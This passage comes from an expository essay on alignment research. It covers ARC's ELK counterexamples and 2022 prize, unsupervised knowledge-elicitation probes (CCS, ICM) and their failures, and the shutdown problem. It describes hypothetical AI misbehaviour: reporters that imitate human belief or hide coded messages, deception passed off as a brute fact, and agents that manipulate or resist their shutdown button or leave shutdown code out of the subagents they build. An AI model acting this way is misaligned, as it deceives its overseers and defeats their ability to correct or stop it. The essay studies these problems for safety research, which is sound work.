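A penalty on complexity is meant to favor the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human thinking. For a large enough predictor, the penalty favors the simulator instead, because the dictionary grows with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the dictionary entry for "person" may be very long.

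A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. Suppose a simulator needs a billion steps to work out what a person would think, and a translator needs one step for each variable it consults. A translator that consults a million variables is a thousand times faster than the simulator. But Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, and a translator that had to consult a tenth of them would be a thousand times slower. They were more hopeful about this penalty because a translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, while a simulator must start from scratch with the video. They couldn't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make this advantage decisive.

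The next penalty applies when a reporter reads the later parts of the predictor's calculation. The predictor has to compute whether the thief takes the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show afterwards. A translator can therefore answer from the earlier parts, but a simulator needs the predicted video.

In the counterexample, a thief hacks the camera first and steals the diamond only if the hack is undetectable. Once the hack has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief is not yet certain to take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it knows that either the diamond is safe or people will think so. It will then report that the diamond is safe when the thief is about to steal it.

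Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing answers across many situations. A simulator might report tampering in one video but not in a nearly identical one, because a clue is visible only in the first. People could notice such inconsistencies and penalise them. But a reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to people, and if that is easier than translating, training will favour it. Christiano and colleagues called this objection far from watertight.

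They remained optimistic, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the problem has a worst-case solution and a 25% chance that a year's work would bring major progress. They had at first thought the hard part was finding *any* training score that favours the translator over the simulator. Several of their penalties did this in the simplest cases, so they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

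### The 2022 prize

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the Builder. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it survived all the known counterexamples, so that the Breaker would need a new one. The rules listed the assumptions behind those counterexamples, for example that the predictor may be vastly larger than the human model, that translation may take arbitrarily long, and that some tampering may leave no trace people could ever find. Entrants could also argue that some of these assumptions were impossible or contradicted each other.

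The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals. Of these, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC grouped about 90% of the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them.

#### Sensitivity to the world

One family of repairs starts from two situations with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A simulator gives the same answer in both situations, while a translator gives different answers. So the trainers might reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the video stays the same.

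A reporter can get this reward by answering at random. Suppose a person who saw the video would think there was a 1% chance that the diamond was gone. The reporter can treat the predictor's internal state as a string of random digits and answer "gone" whenever the last two are 00. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state and fit what a person would believe, but they have nothing to do with the diamond. When the simulator needs much less computation than the translator, this version also needs less. ARC had already listed that assumption, so the best entries in this family received only honourable mentions.

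#### Usefulness to a second AI

Another family of proposals tries to reward informative answers, not just varied ones. A second AI system uses the reporter's answers to do a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter scores well if the second system does. Random answers are unlikely to help a system with limited computing power.

But the reporter can send coded messages. If it can say either "The diamond is safe" or "The diamond's safe", the choice carries one bit of information, and twenty such choices can pick out one of about a million messages. It can also put code in its answers to questions that people can't check. If the true answer to a question is yes 99 times out of 100, a truthful answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, while an answer used as code, with yes and no equally likely, carries a full bit. The reporter can therefore be more useful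 to the second system if it ignores the truth.

Some entrants dealt with this by allowing only a few possible replies and checking that the replies agreed with one another. The reporter then has to choose a complete story that fits the video, instead of choosing each answer separately, and encode its message in the choice of story. Encoding the message is easy if the trainers ask about irrelevant things, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. They can drop those questions, but they still have to ask about tampering. When tampering could be invisible, the video doesn't show whether it happened, so the reporter can use its answer to encode part of the message.

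ARC gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed because of simple codes, since a reporter can nearly always vary its wording. The more elaborate codes work only if there is an efficient way to hide a message in the choice of a consistent story. This was a new pessimistic assumption about the world, so ARC awarded prizes to the entries that forced it to make that assumption.

#### Different counterexamples with the same structure

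It wasn't always clear whether a counterexample was new. Several entrants proposed penalising a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's variables. The scenario in which a thief hacks the camera before attempting the theft defeats this proposal too, because a reporter may need fewer variables to see that the hack is undetectable than to find out whether the theft happened. The ELK report had used the same scenario against a penalty for reading variables too late. ARC wrote that such cases are "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure".

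In both cases the Breaker asks what the penalty measures, then describes a world in which predicting human belief is penalised less than finding out the truth. This makes it easy to generate counterexamples to new penalties, though each counterexample still has to be consistent. In the contest rules, ARC recommended a more general version of this approach: looking for cases where the model does whatever minimises its training penalty.

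Sam Marks's prizewinning proposal failed in a slightly different way. It required that a reporter's answers not jump when the world changes only slightly. If a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, a simulator will say that the diamond is gone until the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch, and then suddenly say that it is safe. A translator's answers don't jump. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case a tiny internal change, such as adding the word "not", could represent a huge change in the world. The translator's answers would then seem to jump too. This counterexample depends on how the predictor stores its knowledge as well as how much it has.

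### Failure stories for whole classes of algorithms

Christiano had explained the thinking behind these games in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between inventing an alignment algorithm and inventing a plausible story about how it could go badly wrong. He tries to find a story that defeats a whole class of algorithms, because otherwise he might spend years repairing one version after another.

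Iterated amplification is one such class. People judge an AI system's work with the help of AI assistants, which can call on further assistants, so that one hard judgment becomes many easy ones. In Christiano's failure story, an AI system learns a model of the world by fitting an enormous number of videos. Finding the model takes far more computation than the system can do when it answers a question, and produces far too many intermediate results for it to store, so nobody can split the work into pieces that assistants could check. People who refuse to use the model lose out to competitors who do, but using it may lead to a plan in which something disastrous happens off camera. Christiano applied the same story to debate.

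Imitative generalisation was supposed to solve this problem by finding a model that people could understand. Christiano's story against it goes as follows:

1. The best model of the videos describes the world atom by atom.
2. The model can read the camera's recordings directly from the atoms that store them, so it doesn't need concepts such as "person" or "diamond" to predict the next frame.
3. The search scores each model by how plausible it is and how well it predicts. Adding an explanation of which atoms make up a diamond gives the model more to get wrong and doesn't improve its predictions, so it lowers the score.
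4. The search therefore leaves the explanation out, and people can't tell what the model implies about the diamond.

Christiano then noticed that this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself atom by atom while also simulating everything else. He called this a temporary sigh of relief. He changed the story so that the AI system used shortcuts for some parts of the world, but he kept the conclusion. The system's concepts could still be more detailed than human ones, or just alien to people, and the search would still have no reason to explain them.

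This applies Lakatos's method to the counterexample, since a failure story is also an argument with steps. One step, the atom-by-atom simulation, was false, and Christiano replaced it with one that led to the same conclusion. Lakatos's pupils never needed to repair the hollow cube, because they could all count its faces. But nobody can write down a whole world in full detail, so Christiano's readers have to trust his judgment that the revised story is consistent. He said the story could probably happen.

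Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano decides that a story is good enough. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. Shah pointed out that one could always say that the AI system had learned a habit that turned out to be disastrous in some circumstance its designers hadn't foreseen, which seems to defeat every scheme. Christiano agreed that such a story is plausible, but he wants it to also explain what the system learned and why that leads it to kill people. He keeps adding details until he finds a contradiction or is convinced that there isn't one. They agreed that this takes judgment, and Shah did not think he could apply the method himself.

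### What repeated failure shows

The case against relying on better data alone is quite strong. However people produce the labels, a reporter can in principle learn to predict the labelling process. A reporter that does this will miss whatever the process misses, even if the predictor knows it. ARC therefore suspected that trainers would have to look inside the model. It did not claim to have proved this, and said that a clever enough way of penalising behaviour might still work.

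There is less reason to think every penalty on the reporter's structure must fail. Each counterexample describes a predictor for which simulation incurs a lower penalty on one or a few measures. Showing that the problem is insoluble would require a single consistent case in which every practical training method fails. ARC's list of assumptions is a step towards such a case, but the contest rules did not settle whether all the assumptions could hold at once. Christiano wrote that a convincing account of why alignment is impossible would also be a kind of victory for his research. In 2021, he, Cotra and Xu said nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

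The number of failed proposals adds little to this. ARC had already considered most of the approaches that entrants suggested and was surprised by how similar the entries were, so the 197 entries amount to far fewer independent attempts. ARC was also both Breaker and judge, and it admitted that its standards had varied slightly during the contest.

The prizewinning entries did make some progress, since they forced ARC to make further pessimistic assumptions. This doesn't count under the worst-case rule, because one consistent case is enough to reject a method, however many assumptions that case needs. But the number of assumptions matters to a developer deciding whether to use a method. If a method fails only when three assumptions all hold, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of holding, it will fail at most one time in eight. Nobody knows the real odds, and a very capable predictor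 might well satisfy all three for the same reason. Still, a developer can't tell from the counterexamples alone whether a method will fail often or almost never, which is part of Turner's complaint about the Builder and Breaker game.

These failures give good reason to reject the schemes as worst-case solutions and some reason to expect similar schemes to fail, but they don't show that the problem has no solution.

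### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, ARC had shifted from ELK to a more general agenda built around the *matching sampling principle*, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. ARC now wants to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its internal workings, without assuming that it will behave on new inputs as it did on tested ones.

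In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer uses an example about numbers to explain the difference between ordinary sampling and ARC's kind of estimate. Every whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of a thousand checked numbers add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the remaining numbers resemble the sample, so it gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimate starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the unchecked numbers contribute nothing and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero. If this is badly wrong, some structure in the numbers should explain the error, and the estimator can take that structure into account.

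The matching sampling principle is the claim that for typical networks of any given design, some estimate of this kind is at least as good as sampling. ARC has found an estimate that beats sampling for a simple type of network with random weights. Trained networks are much harder to handle this way because training gives them structure. Winer describes the hoped-for procedure as recording new structure as it appears during training, using the record to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and then training the network to lower that estimate. In principle, this could reveal a failure too rare to turn up in any test.

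Watching the training is meant to address a problem that also came up in the prize contest. Some entrants had proposed looking for a model of human thinking inside the reporter. ARC replied that a reporter could contain a scrambled human simulator that nobody could recognise. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with each input. That would defeat any method that examines only the finished network, but someone who had watched the network develop might still understand it.

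*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the part of the agenda closest to the SmartVault. It would check whether an output looks good for the usual reason. The picture of the diamond on the screen would raise an alarm, because such a video usually comes from a diamond in the room. Winer says he can't explain how this would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. He says work on it is mostly on hold.

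David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left with serious doubts about the agenda and explained them in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One is that some regularities have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is what people write, and an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But then it might also include as a brute fact that the model always behaves well when people ask it to, which could leave deception undetected. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan now allows brute facts only about the data. Everything the network computes needs an explanation, and "this model always behaves well" is far too complicated to count as a simple fact about the data. The researcher considered the new position bolder and easier to refute.

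Christiano came back in 2026 as ARC's executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. In the discussion below the post, he adds that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

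Even if both bets succeed, a version of the human simulator's blind spot could remain. Christiano suggests asking the estimator how likely it is that people would find something horribly wrong if they investigated. That probability should jump when an AI system starts trying to take over, unless the system could do so in a way that people would miss even if they investigated. He thinks answering such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, but that ARC would eventually need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, not only about the observations. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

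## Contrast-consistent search: a counterexample found by experiment

ARC's counterexamples are mostly hypothetical. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tackles a similar problem but runs on ordinary language models, so critics could look for counterexamples by experiment. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed CCS as a way to find a model's latent knowledge even when its output is false.

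A model trained to imitate text may repeat common misconceptions. Training a lie detector on human labels could produce another human simulator, so CCS uses no labels.

### Searching without labels

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. CCS trains a *probe*, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues wanted this number to be the probability that the text is true. The method has four steps:

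1. Write out each yes-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe might learn only which word came last.
4. Adjust the probe's weights to make a score called the loss as small as possible.

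If the probe gives the "Yes" version probability p⁺ and the "No" version probability p⁻, the loss for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes low confidence and is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas if both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25. To get a single answer, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85, or "Yes", in the first example.

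The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues described a way that could in principle settle this without labels. In their tests, though, they used whichever choice was more accurate, so accuracy on a test set couldn't fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six language models from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. These are the average results for five of the models, excluding T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

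| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model's own answer | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Use its answer, adjusted so that half are "Yes" | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Probe trained with correct labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's adjusted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which was early evidence that a probe can recover correct answers when the model's output is wrong.

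### A probe for any feature

Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. If so, a probe with a low loss has probably found what the model knows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss, so a low loss alone is no reason to believe that a probe has found what the model knows.

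Suppose we add a random word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of both versions of each question. One probe tracks the truth, and another answers "Yes" whenever the word is "shed".

| Question | Added word | Correct answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Word probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | banana | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | shed | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | shed | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

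In every row, each probe's two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both probes have zero loss. But the word probe gets two of the three answers wrong. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h likewise gives zero loss for any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem. It shows that any probe can be changed to follow any other rule for answering the questions without changing its loss, once an asymmetry in the loss is corrected. Wherever the probe and the rule disagree, the change replaces each of the probe's probabilities with one minus that probability, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it rewards answers near 0 and not answers near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected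 this asymmetry, which makes the confidence term 0.01 in both cases.

These theorems don't show that CCS will find such a probe, or even that a weighted sum of activations can express it. The word probe has to detect a combination, "Yes" with "shed" or "No" with "banana". Detecting "shed" alone isn't enough, because "shed" appears in both versions of the question and p⁺ would then equal p⁻. The probe can detect the combination only if the model's activations represent it in a suitable form.

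Subtracting the averages wouldn't remove it. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for that combination and −1 otherwise. If half the questions end in each word, this number averages zero over the "Yes" versions and zero over the "No" versions, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. The subtraction preserves a signal for truth for the same reason when half the correct answers are "Yes".

### Random words and Alice's opinions

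Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether this happens in real models. They used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the smaller T5. They trained CCS 50 times in each setting, changing only the random starting weights. They also tried two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into clusters.

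Each prompt contained a film review and a question about whether it was positive or negative. Half the prompts ended with "Banana" and half with "Shed". CCS, PCA and k-means had all done well on Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, but with the extra words their accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means now mostly identified the extra word. A substantial number of the CCS probes also identified it, with 100% accuracy, while others did not. A probe trained with correct labels still classified the reviews well, so the model's activations still contained the information.

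In a more realistic test than adding random bananas, each prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment poorly, and this time the CCS probes weren't split. The effect was weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

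The probes may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, or, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. In either case, they had learned something other than whether the review was positive.

In a third test, the prompt showed Alice classifying short texts by topic and explained that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her opinion on the question at hand. On Chinchilla, nearly half the CCS probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers there, and the instruction-following T5 was accurate throughout.

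Farquhar and colleagues also tried three prompts without an added distraction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included instructions to interpret the questions literally and avoid myths. A user without labels could not have known which prompt worked best.

### What the theorems and the experiments refute

The theorems show that a low loss doesn't imply that the method has found knowledge. By themselves they are only a local counterexample, since a method can work even if its loss function doesn't explain why. They also don't rule out a weaker version of the argument, that few of the features a language model *actually represents* satisfy the conditions.

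The experiments count against that version, because the models represented at least one rival feature well enough for a simple probe to find it, and CCS often found that feature instead. If the guarantee is that CCS returns the model's knowledge, the banana probe is both a local and a global counterexample. Burns and colleagues claimed less, calling their work a proof of concept, but using CCS to detect a model's lies requires something close to that guarantee.

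The objection that the tests used contrived prompts would be reasonable against a claim that CCS usually fails, but Farquhar and colleagues needed only to show that it can fail. A defender of CCS could narrow the guarantee to data in which truth is the most prominent feature. But users can't easily check this condition, because the method is for questions whose answers they don't know.

### Whether training prefers the truth

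Although many probes have the same loss, training might still tend to find the truthful one. The accuracy of 71.2% is evidence for this, because if CCS picked features at random, most of its probes would score close to 50%, even after choosing the better of the two readings. Burns and colleagues also found that truth was often prominent enough for PCA to pick up.

But that finding makes it doubtful that consistency was responsible. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation, based on Burns and colleagues' figures, that the PCA method is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. In their own experiments, the two methods also agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from comparing "Yes" with "No" in datasets where the correct answer happens to be the main thing that differs.

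Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's suggestion that the rival features may be few enough to list and check. They argue that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people could help a model predict internet text, and that all of these beliefs could be consistent under negation. They expect the same difficulty for future methods that add more consistency conditions, but their proof does not cover this.

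The 2022 interpretation still appears in some later work. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) treats the output of a CCS probe as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true.

### Adding mutual predictability

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to meet Farquhar's objection with an extra condition. Burns was a co-author. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), doesn't use a probe. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a language model finds *mutually predictable*, which means that the model can guess each label after seeing the others. The score for a set of labels is

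α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. With four labels, the sum is about −0.4 if the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, and about −2.8 if it gives each one 0.5. The count of contradictions stops the search from labelling everything "true", which would also be easy to predict. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, usually keeping changes that improve the score.

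Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS on checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to TruthfulQA, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). They scored CCS using its best layer and the better of the two ways to read its output.

| Test | CCS | ICM | Training on human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
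| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

They also gave models pairs of blog posts and asked which one a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time. ICM scored about 80%, as did training on correct labels. A method that only reproduced human guesses would have scored around 60%, so ICM was not behaving like a human simulator on this task. Starting the search from entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA reduced ICM's accuracy only moderately. Compared with the 2022 results, this is much better evidence that a search without labels can favour correct answers.

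But mutual predictability favours any single concept that the model can apply reliably. If the labels in a film-review dataset recorded whether Alice liked each film, a model that had seen a hundred of them should be able to predict the next one easily. The new condition therefore excludes random labels but not labels that record other people's opinions.

Wen and colleagues built a task to show a related limitation. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance at identifying this person's favourites, because the preference was unrelated to how the model judged poems. They concluded that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is already salient to the model, and that people would still have to check whether a model interprets their instructions as intended.

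### Harder tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data with rival features. One was a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They didn't run ICM itself, but earlier work had found the related method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

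In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt said that a professor favoured one of them, which was picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution instead shifted most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and changing its verb tense shifted most by less than 2. This is what we'd expect if the methods follow whatever feature is most prominent. Cluster-Norm, a published technique for reducing the effect of such features, didn't appreciably help CCS or PCA in the professor test.

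The researchers also used political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, except those that combined many PCA directions. This result is harder to dismiss than the banana result because nobody had inserted a distraction.

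Unbalanced data could also cause problems. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting the two averages should also remove the difference between true and false. CCS did get worse at judging maths solutions when all the training solutions were correct, but surprisingly it did as well as before, or better, when they were all incorrect. When the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on at least 99% safe examples, no method that relied on unlabelled examples scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task scored 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

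Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should have been unsure about the political claims, but the methods were often about as confident about them as about the maths. According to their summary, the method that feeds labels back to the model ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, which is a very coherent set of labels but not knowledge.

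Researchers hoped that using many probes at once, or adding labels from easier questions, would single out the truth. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of methods such as ICM. It argues that maximising coherence favours behaviour that a pretrained model can describe briefly, and that using a pretrained model to measure simplicity gives the tightest worst-case guarantee of the available options. But that guarantee may still be weak, and "agree with the professor" can also be described briefly. The paper calls the whole training process semi-supervised, so its argument doesn't show that coherence can identify the truth without outside information.

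### What an average accuracy can show

An average accuracy well above chance shows that a model's activations contain information about the answers and that the method can often extract it. It can also justify using the method on more questions of the same kind, if occasional errors are tolerable. It doesn't show which feature the method has found, because two features can give the same answer to almost every question in a test.

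The anti-capitalist Alice example shows that a high average accuracy can hide consistent errors in one category. The topic dataset has fourteen categories, one of which is "company". If they were equally common, a probe that was always wrong about companies and always right about everything else would score 13/14, or about 93%. That is higher than any average accuracy in the 2022 results, including those of probes trained with correct labels. Farquhar and colleagues noticed the problem because they made half of their texts about companies and reported the accuracy on them separately.

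Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data that contains such rival features. A method that passes deserves more trust than one with a high average on ordinary benchmarks, but researchers can only test for rivals they have thought of. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method used to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Researchers would have no correct labels to check the method against, so it could fail without anyone finding out until the consequences were catastrophic.

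## Shutdownable agents: a theorem against a class of designs and the premise it needs

Farquhar and colleagues proved their theorems about a single training score. A theorem can also count against a whole class of designs, without a separate counterexample to each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved such theorems about AI systems with an off switch, and has since proposed a design meant to escape them.

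Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that does three things:

1. It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise, it pursues its goals competently.

A game-playing program such as DeepMind's MuZero meets the first two requirements because it doesn't know that people could shut it down. The problem is to find an agent that knows about the button and could interfere with it, but has no reason to. The agent also shouldn't want people to press the button, because it might do damage to get them to press it. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it wants what people want, but Thornley is looking for a design that works even if the agent has the wrong goal.

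### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone watching an AI system with a finger on a detonator. A capable system could simply take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper Armstrong co-wrote, analysed a version of this idea. Their agent acts once, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal goal for when nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal for when somebody does. If shutting down is worth too little to the agent, it will try to prevent a press, and if it is worth too much, it will try to cause one. The designers therefore add a correction to the payoff for shutting down:

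f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a]

Here a is the agent's first action, Uₙ measures success at the normal goal and Uₛ measures success at shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 1 from shutting down. The correction is 9, so both cases are worth 10. If it comes to expect 100 from carrying on, the correction rises to 99. The agent always shuts down after a press, and it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

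Soares and colleagues also required the agent to ensure that any agents it builds obey the shutdown button. They found that it won't give up any utility to do this either. Suppose it is writing software for building machinery. The project is worth 10 if the machines ignore the button and 9.99 if the agent makes them obey it. Machines that keep running after a press reduce the shutdown payoff to −1,000, but the correction added to that payoff rises to 1,010, so the agent still counts a press as worth 10. It therefore leaves out the shutdown code to gain 0.01.

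Strictly, this violates only one of the five requirements, since the agent itself still shuts down. But people press a shutdown button to stop whatever the system has set going, so the failure defeats the button's purpose. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown in *Human Control* (2023) includes any subagents. Soares and colleagues thought this failure would be hard to fix, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent.

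They also found that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected payoff given no press would be 10, and the correction would make a press worth 10 too. So the agent builds the arm. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after any bad news, so that people would press the button. For the same reason, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads.

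This violates the requirements not to cause or prevent a press, though the agent still obeys the button. Soares and colleagues had proved that the agent won't give anything up to change the *probability* of a press. The coin example is consistent with that proof but refutes the inference that such an agent has no reason to tamper with the button, because the agent still cares about the circumstances in which a press happens. The coin is therefore both a local and a global counterexample. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem.

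Not everyone accepts all the requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI system the goal of shutting itself down, so that if it escapes human control, it will switch itself off instead of harming anyone. They accept that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem is not so serious. Their proposal replaces the original guarantee with a different one.

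### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of a normal goal and a shutdown goal would meet all their requirements. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents, including some that don't maximise expected utility. The theorems concern an agent's preferences between *trajectories* (complete sequences of events and actions) and between *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to trajectories).

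The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the chance of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't mind having tampered with the button, and cares only about what follows.
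- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between lotteries that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whichever of two lotteries it prefers.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it would rather stay on, and to cause one if it would rather be off.

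The obvious response is to give the agent no preference about when it shuts down. The second theorem shows why this is difficult if its preferences are also *complete*, meaning that for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or ranks them equally. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, and it prefers X⁺ to X even slightly, then it also prefers X⁺ to Y.

1. By completeness, the agent ranks X and Y equally, so each is at least as good as the other.
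2. X⁺ is at least as good as X, which is at least as good as Y, so by transitivity X⁺ is at least as good as Y.
3. Suppose Y were also at least as good as X⁺. Since X is at least as good as Y, X would then be at least as good as X⁺, which contradicts the agent's preference for X⁺.
4. The agent therefore prefers X⁺ to Y.

Thornley gives the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short or a long life and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long life. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to the short one. So for each short life, there is at most one long life where the agent lacks a preference between the two, which makes at most 6 such pairs. In the other 30 or more, it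 prefers either the short life or the long one, which often gives it a reason to tamper with the button.

The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes tamper even when it has to give up a lot to do so. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it shuts down tomorrow or spends tomorrow discovering nothing. It must then prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today followed by shutdown, so it would give up today's 50 facts to stay on. People want agents to be patient because impatient agents are less useful, but the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown.

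### Which condition to give up

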